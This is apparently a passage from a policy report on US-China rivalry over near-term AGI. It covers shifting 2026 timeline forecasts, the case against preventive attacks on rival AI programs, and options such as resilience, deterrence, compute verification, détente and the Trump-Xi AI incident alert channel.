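Skeptics most fear the needless attack in the lower left. The panic in the upper right could also lead to an attack, and keeping officials skeptical would make it more likely. Officials who are right to dismiss near-term AGI can also get into trouble, because AI doesn't have to be AGI to break into another country's computers.

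Since nobody knows which row is true, it makes sense to look for policies that do tolerably well in both. Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They suggest that officials choose the world they think most likely, but also ask which policies would work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the guess was wrong.

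A preventive attack does badly on this test. It could help only if AGI is near, catching up is hard and the attack succeeds, and no government can undo an attack. The method also treats how fast AI will advance and how long a lead will last as separate questions, so an official who revises their view on one doesn't automatically revise it on the other.

### What the forecasts say in late 2026

Doubt about near-term AGI has become harder to defend during 2026, although forecasters still disagree by decades:

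| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Median AI expert | April to May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if it comes this century |
| Median superforecaster | April to May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2047, if it comes this century |
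| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo and his colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

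The panel's near-term forecasts are already beginning to look cautious. The institute also asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

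Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is more capable still, so the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Within a year, then, Kokotajlo went from expecting automated coders in late 2029 to expecting something more capable in 2027.

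In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the latest change. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main result.

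Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since a company could automate its own research well before AI beat good professionals in every office job, but they probably don't explain two decades of it. Most of the expert panel answered before the Anthropic result in May, and all of them before METR's estimate of the acceleration, so the more recent forecasts deserve extra weight. But a group that moves its forecast by a year or two within months may move it back again, possibly after a government has already bombed a rival because of it.

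Lindsay singled out the group's scenario "AI 2027" as an example of false precision. The group graded its own predictions in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found AI progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, a good result for a forecast that Lindsay dismissed. The scenario was less accurate about China. In the scenario, the Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and gives them very high priority by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

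AI advanced almost as quickly as the scenario described, but none of the government reaction it described had happened. Faster progress in AI does not necessarily make leaders believe that AI will be decisive.

It also doesn't show that they should. The experts on the institute's panel thought that by 2040 AI would most likely have an impact like that of electricity, which changed every economy without giving one country lasting control over the others. They gave a 35% chance to a larger impact, comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. Even a change that large would not necessarily favor whoever got there first. The cryptography discoveries of 2026 are some evidence that a lead in AI could bring sudden military benefits. If AI is speeding up its own development, a leading company might also pull further ahead, but neither possibility shows that anyone could find all of a rival's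 submarines.

Given this year's evidence, an official might reasonably raise the chance that AGI is near from 20% to 60% but leave the chance that it would be decisive at 10%. The chance that AGI is both near and decisive would then rise from 2% to 6%. That is just enough to justify the modest precaution described earlier, but far below the 75% required for an attack. To reach 75%, the official would have to be about 87% sure of each belief.

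## What can governments do if AGI may be near?

An official who thinks there is a 6% chance that AGI is near and will be decisive may face a rival whose leaders put the chance at 60%. Precautions therefore have to influence a frightened rival government as well as protect against whatever effects AGI has.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

Karl Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues sorts the options into three approaches. A government can protect its AI program so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival and reward it for leaving the program alone. An inequality shows how the three fit together. The rival gains by attacking if

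**s × G > k + a × R**

Here s is the chance that the attack works, and G is what the rival's leaders think they would gain by stopping the program. On the other side, k is the cost of the operation, a is the chance that the victim works out who did it and responds, and R is the harm the response would do.

Suppose a government is considering covert sabotage, with s at 50%, G at 100, k at 5, a at 30% and R at 100. The table shows how different measures would change its decision:

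| What changes | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 35 | Attack |
| Protection cuts the chance of success to 30% | 30 | 35 | Hold back |
| A stronger threat raises the harm of the response to 160 | 50 | 53 | Hold back |
| Better detective work raises the chance of being caught to 50% | 50 | 55 | Hold back |
| Reassurance lowers the perceived gain to 60 | 30 | 35 | Hold back |
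| The first three measures together, but the perceived gain is 1,000 | 300 | 85 | Attack |

Protection can make a rival less likely to judge that force would succeed with bearable consequences, which is step four of the chain from belief to attack. A state can intercept attacks, hide or disguise its facilities, harden them, and keep spares, including in allied countries. These measures are useful between governments that distrust each other because they do not require the rival to believe a promise or a threat.

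However, the state must spend money on protection and accept slower AI development before any attack occurs. Protection must also cover chip plants, power lines, software and researchers, because an attacker will look for the weakest. Private companies own most of the American facilities and may resist the expense. Mueller adds that protection deters attackers only if attacking requires resources or carries risk. A cheap, anonymous hacking attempt may be worth making even if it has a tiny chance of success.

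His full name for this approach is "protect and preempt", because a state could also destroy the weapons that threaten its AI program. Between the United States and China, such an attack might start the war the approach is meant to prevent.

Threats to retaliate also work on step four, by making an attack worse for the rival. They may be cheaper than protection, since the United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China. But a threat to damage only the rival's AI sector may not be enough. Mueller and his RAND colleagues have pointed out that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for damaging the leader's more valuable one. In that case, the threat has to reach beyond AI, and the rival may then doubt that anyone would carry it out over a failed training run.

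Governments could make retaliation more believable by putting AI facilities near cities, where an attack would kill more people. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centers in remote places under MAIM, because they worry more about what happens if deterrence fails.

The greatest weakness of threats to retaliate is the difficulty of attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack. Nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously, but a government might corrupt software or recruit an employee without leaving clear evidence. Such threats will hardly deter a government that expects to stay hidden. The attacks that are easiest to hide may also do less damage, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

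If a country threatens to punish hidden sabotage of its AI program, good investigators can help it identify saboteurs and avoid punishing anyone for an accident. Their work doesn't threaten anyone who has left the program alone. Mueller calls the ability to attribute attacks "unequivocally desirable", which is true of few other measures.

Reassurance addresses step three, the fear that a hostile rival's AGI would permanently weaken a state. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders attacked in 1941 because the alternative looked so bad to them. A government can improve its rival's alternative to attacking by sharing technology, opening its programs to some inspection, or letting American and Chinese companies develop AI together. He suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure China somewhat, if it expected America's partners to restrain the United States.

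The approach is hard for the two governments to carry out. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious audience will notice whatever fits its suspicions. Promised rewards can also stop once the balance of power has shifted, which is the commitment problem again. Mueller therefore favors benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. He thinks reassurance may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

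### Riding out the transition

*AGI Rideout*, a strategy Frelinger and Mueller published with RAND in April 2026, centers on protection. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb the first strike and still respond, as both Cold War superpowers could. The paper borrows from the developments that stabilized that rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, and learn to quickly counter any new military capabilities a rival's AI produces.

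Resilience gives Beijing less reason to attack, because an attack would probably fail. Washington would also have less reason to attack if it could produce countermeasures, because it could expect to cope if China got AGI first. The ability to produce countermeasures also weakens the belief that AGI would be decisive, which is step two of the chain.

The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it down. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique that praises the diagnosis and doubts the remedy, lists the assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint would depend on:

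- The United States gets to AGI first.
- The benefits arrive quickly.
- No rival attacks in the meantime.
- The advantage lasts.
- American society copes with the disruption.

Each of these may be plausible, but a sprint makes sense only if all five are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Resilience is also useful in many of the cases where at least one is false, including the one in which AGI takes decades.

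According to the critique, the paper proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for new threats. The critique objects that new defense bureaucracies often slow things down. It also argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that spies could tell when a rival is about to reach AGI while expecting an intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time.

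These are different tasks, and the second is often easier. A new drone has to go through tests, factories and exercises, all of which leave traces, while software leaves far fewer. A state that privately discovered a weakness in cryptography, as American companies did in 2026, could use it without building anything visible.

A very fast intelligence explosion would be even harder to withstand. If each month of AI research produced more than the last, countermeasures might always arrive too late, and resilience would only delay defeat. The strategy then depends on James Fearon's argument that a large nuclear arsenal would survive a rival's AGI. If he is right, the United States and China can both survive being late with many other defenses. A country without nuclear weapons would be in a worse position.

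The critique reports that Frelinger and Mueller consider their strategy relatively cheap, but it expects spare data centers, hardening and new agencies to be a tax on innovation. Jackson (2026) offers a partial answer in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He writes mainly about accidents, which he argues will be a normal part of using AI in complicated systems. He concludes that a country should care about the benefits that remain after it has paid for the damage.

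Suppose the first country to use advanced AI gains 100 a year and loses 40 a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. The first country is ahead by 120 at that point, but the second closes the gap by 20 a year and catches up after six more years. Backups and protected power supplies would reduce losses from both accidents and sabotage, so the savings from fewer accidents would offset some of Rideout's cost. This argument won't persuade a leader who thinks a two-year lead would be decisive.

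### A promise not to strike

Mazarr's proposal, *Resilient Equilibrium*, also calls for resilience, but adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Each country would gather better intelligence on the other's programs and on accidents and misuse. The United States would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would prepare all of society for disruption, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, public training and plans for running essential services when systems fail.

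The promise is the opposite of MAIM's threats of sabotage. Mazarr doesn't think a promise would be enough by itself, because the two governments trust each other too little. It would be a start, and the United States could support it by not using new AI capabilities to coerce other countries. An official in either government who proposed sabotaging a foreign data center would also have to argue for breaking a public commitment.

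Because Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, he worries less about one country suddenly dominating the rest than about a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists with AI-designed diseases and AI systems that do harm on their own. Most of these dangers would largely remain after an attack on a Chinese data center, but China's help might reduce them a lot.

Mazarr admits that leaders could believe in a sudden transition even if the real one is gradual. He finds that neither government believes this so far, but that a single, profound threshold could change their minds. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that his case for gradual change has become harder to make this year. But his case also depends on factories and armies, which may not change as fast as research does.

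The third part of his plan conflicts with the first. If both countries refuse to fall behind, each will speed up whenever it suspects the other of doing so, and the result may look like a race. A state can reduce this pressure by deciding how large a gap it could safely tolerate. Resilience makes the tolerable gap larger, which is a good reason to build resilience first.

### What could inspectors check?

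A promise is more credible if someone can check it. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wants baseline standards for AI developers, ways to verify compliance, and incentives to comply. He would also monitor computing power, which is easier to measure than ideas.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows roughly the largest training run possible in that time, without reading any code. The count can reassure a rival that fears a sprint needing ten times as much computation.

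The method fails if the country hides chips or rents them abroad. It also becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient, and the chip count doesn't show what the model is for.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also contributed to the collection, explain why that last problem is so hard. They say the difficulty depends on whether inspectors can tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart, and on how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is used in few places and has its own buildings, so inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. The civilian and military versions of AI may be nearly identical, and both are widespread. To check an AI system, an inspector might have to see its code, its training data and how the army uses it.

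Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal too much sensitive information. They conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for the large models that companies adapt to many purposes.

They propose to regulate the weapons that use AI instead, and to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones. Governments have created such differences before. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and satellite rockets stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had moved missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Observers could then tell missiles from space rockets, although nobody had designed the difference for arms control.

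A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", would do something similar on purpose. Its members might require digital watermarks in military AI, special chips, separate networks, or records that let an auditor trace how a system reached a decision. Countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from members would have to accept the same rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of nuclear technology and restrict sales to outsiders.

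Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells for more, and some large retailers sell only certified wood. American chemical firms accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the diamond trade, governments provide customs checks that no company could run itself. Governments will be major buyers of AI, so they can offer similar incentives.

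The cartel would reduce the fear that a rival is hiding new weapons among civilian products, but it would do much less to reduce the fear of AGI itself. For example, a watermark on American missile software would not reassure a Chinese official who thinks that a general-purpose model in a commercial data center will make the United States dominant.

Vaynman and Volpe set three conditions for the cartel. The first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive advantage that lets it eliminate its adversaries, cheating must not bring large or lasting gains, and the rules must not expose company secrets. Without these conditions, they write, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for anyone to sign. The cartel therefore suits governments that have already rejected the belief that AGI would be decisive, and would probably collapse among governments that hold it.

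They also assumed in 2025 that advances toward AGI would mostly be public, because companies profit from announcing them. The cryptography discoveries of 2026 don't fit that assumption.

### The case for détente

Enemies have agreed to arms control before, even when conditions looked poor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1957 Henry Kissinger argued that threatening all-out nuclear war over every dispute was too dangerous for anyone to believe. The Cuban missile crisis followed five years later. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their arsenals and nuclear tests and tried to stop other countries from getting the bomb, during the period of reduced tension called *détente*.

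Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies. He wants a rapid move to a new détente based on AI arms control, and argues that less competition with China would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly toward each other.

The two races are connected through politics as well as money. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by an OpenAI co-founder, says AI rules would help China gain superiority. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. An understanding with Beijing would remove the main argument against stricter rules at home, though OpenAI and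 Anthropic would still compete for the same customers.

Détente may therefore be politically easier than it looks. In a poll Ferguson cites, 76 percent of Americans, including many in both parties, said AI needed regulation. But verifying compliance would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile silos, and a few hidden missiles would not have changed much because both superpowers could already destroy each other. An AI agreement would have to deal with Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and a leader who believes AGI would be decisive would regard even one hidden program as a catastrophe.

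The order of events in the Cold War is also discouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union became much more serious about arms control after they had nearly gone to war. Anyone who wants détente before an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis has to persuade leaders who have not been through one.

### What Trump and Xi have set up

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. CNAS reports that when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks did not cover chip export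 controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system and a regular dialogue on AI at the White House a few days later. They did not agree to slow down. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

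In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. They were due to continue the talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. The American rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the summit's second day.

A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel, which incidents it would cover, or what either side should do after an alert. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders chose the term, while China's foreign ministry calls them an AI dialogue.

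The channel could help a good deal with accidents that look like attacks, though it wouldn't change the belief that AGI would be decisive. Imagine again that an American AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese power company, and that a Chinese investigator puts the chance of sabotage at 60%. Suppose Washington would promptly report 80% of real accidents, but would also falsely report 20% of its own sabotage as accidents. A prompt report would then lower the investigator's estimate to about 27%.

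If no report came, the same assumptions would instead raise the estimate to about 86%, because the investigator would expect to have heard about an innocent mistake. Silence therefore looks more suspicious when a reporting channel exists than when there is none.

The American government can report only what it knows, however. Australia learned about the June breach of its Medicare portal three months late. If an AI company took as long to tell the American government about an intrusion in China, the government would have nothing to report through the channel during the weeks when it mattered most, and the Chinese government might take the silence as evidence of guilt. Rules that make companies report incidents quickly to their own government would therefore help as much as a telephone line between capitals.

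The two governments also need to agree in advance on which incidents warrant an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and warned that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many trivial reports that they learn to ignore them, but if it is too high, the incident that starts a crisis may go unreported. Joint exercises with simulated incidents would be a cheap way to find a workable threshold.

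### When a precaution looks like a preparation

A government might harden its data centers because it fears an attack, or because it plans to sprint to AGI and wants protection from sabotage first. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a technological monopoly. Mueller is less worried, because thicker walls and spare data centers add little to a country's ability to attack. That argument should reassure Beijing if it fears American weapons, but not much if it fears American AGI and sees sabotage as its last protection.

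Timing and design can make the purpose of protection clearer. Building it up steadily in quiet years is less alarming than rushing to build it during a crisis over Taiwan. Spreading computing power over many sites may be more reassuring than fortifying a single site, because it usually makes very large training runs harder, and a country in a hurry would avoid that. Washington could also say beforehand what it is protecting and why. None of this would convince a Chinese leader who expected deception, but it would give more moderate officials in Beijing evidence to cite.

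Openness has a similar drawback. A rival could use a list of chip locations, meant for inspectors, to choose targets for an attack, and learning how a laboratory works may help it disrupt the work there. Confirming the location and size of the largest data centers gives away little, because rivals can already see them from space. Network diagrams and security procedures would be far more useful to a saboteur, but an agreement on computing power could work without sharing them.

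Reassurance is hardest when a leader thinks the winner will take everything. In the earlier table, protection, a stronger threat and better attribution together still failed to deter an attacker who expected to gain 1,000. Deterring this attacker with a 50% chance of being caught would require a response that does more than 590 in harm, which in practice probably means a threat of major war.

The useful measures are those that change how valuable such a leader expects AGI to be. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he notes that companies have strong reasons to oversell it and get more attention than the government does. The White House isn't helping when it puts "super intelligence" in the name of its talks with China.

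Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control might also make winning look less attractive. The planned exchange of testing methods could provide such evidence. If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and found the same faults, leaders would have less reason to dismiss the danger as a rival's trick to slow them down.

The same evidence could frighten a government into sabotaging a project it thought was about to lose control of its AI, unless it had a peaceful way to stop it. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, so for now a government that received such a warning could ask the other to pause but could not cite an agreement requiring it.
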